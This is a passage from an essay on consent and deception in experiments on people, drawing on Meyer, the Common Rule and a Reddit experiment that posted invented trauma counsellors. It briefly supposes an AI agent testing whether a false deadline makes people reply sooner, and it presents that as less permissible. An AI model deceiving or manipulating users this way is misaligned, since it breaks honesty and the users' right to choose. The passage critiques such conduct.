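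The Reddit experiment fails the first of these conditions. Nobody was entitled to fill the forum with invented trauma counsellors, so testing this policy was not an alternative to imposing it untested. Meyer also argues that an experiment wrongly takes away a choice only if people had a right to make that choice outside the experiment. The forum's rules had given its users that right. By the same standard, an agent may test two honest wordings of a reminder more freely than it may test whether a false deadline makes people reply sooner.

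People can also consent without knowing the details. Under broad consent, they agree to a general kind of test, and Meyer suggests a short quiz to check that they have understood it. The Common Rule's exemption for harmless behavioural experiments, in force since 2019, permits deception only if people have agreed beforehand that researchers may mislead them or leave them unaware of the purpose. Such consent respects people's choice and still keeps them from anticipating a particular probe. But those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so an agent that tests only volunteers can't assume that everyone else will respond the same way.
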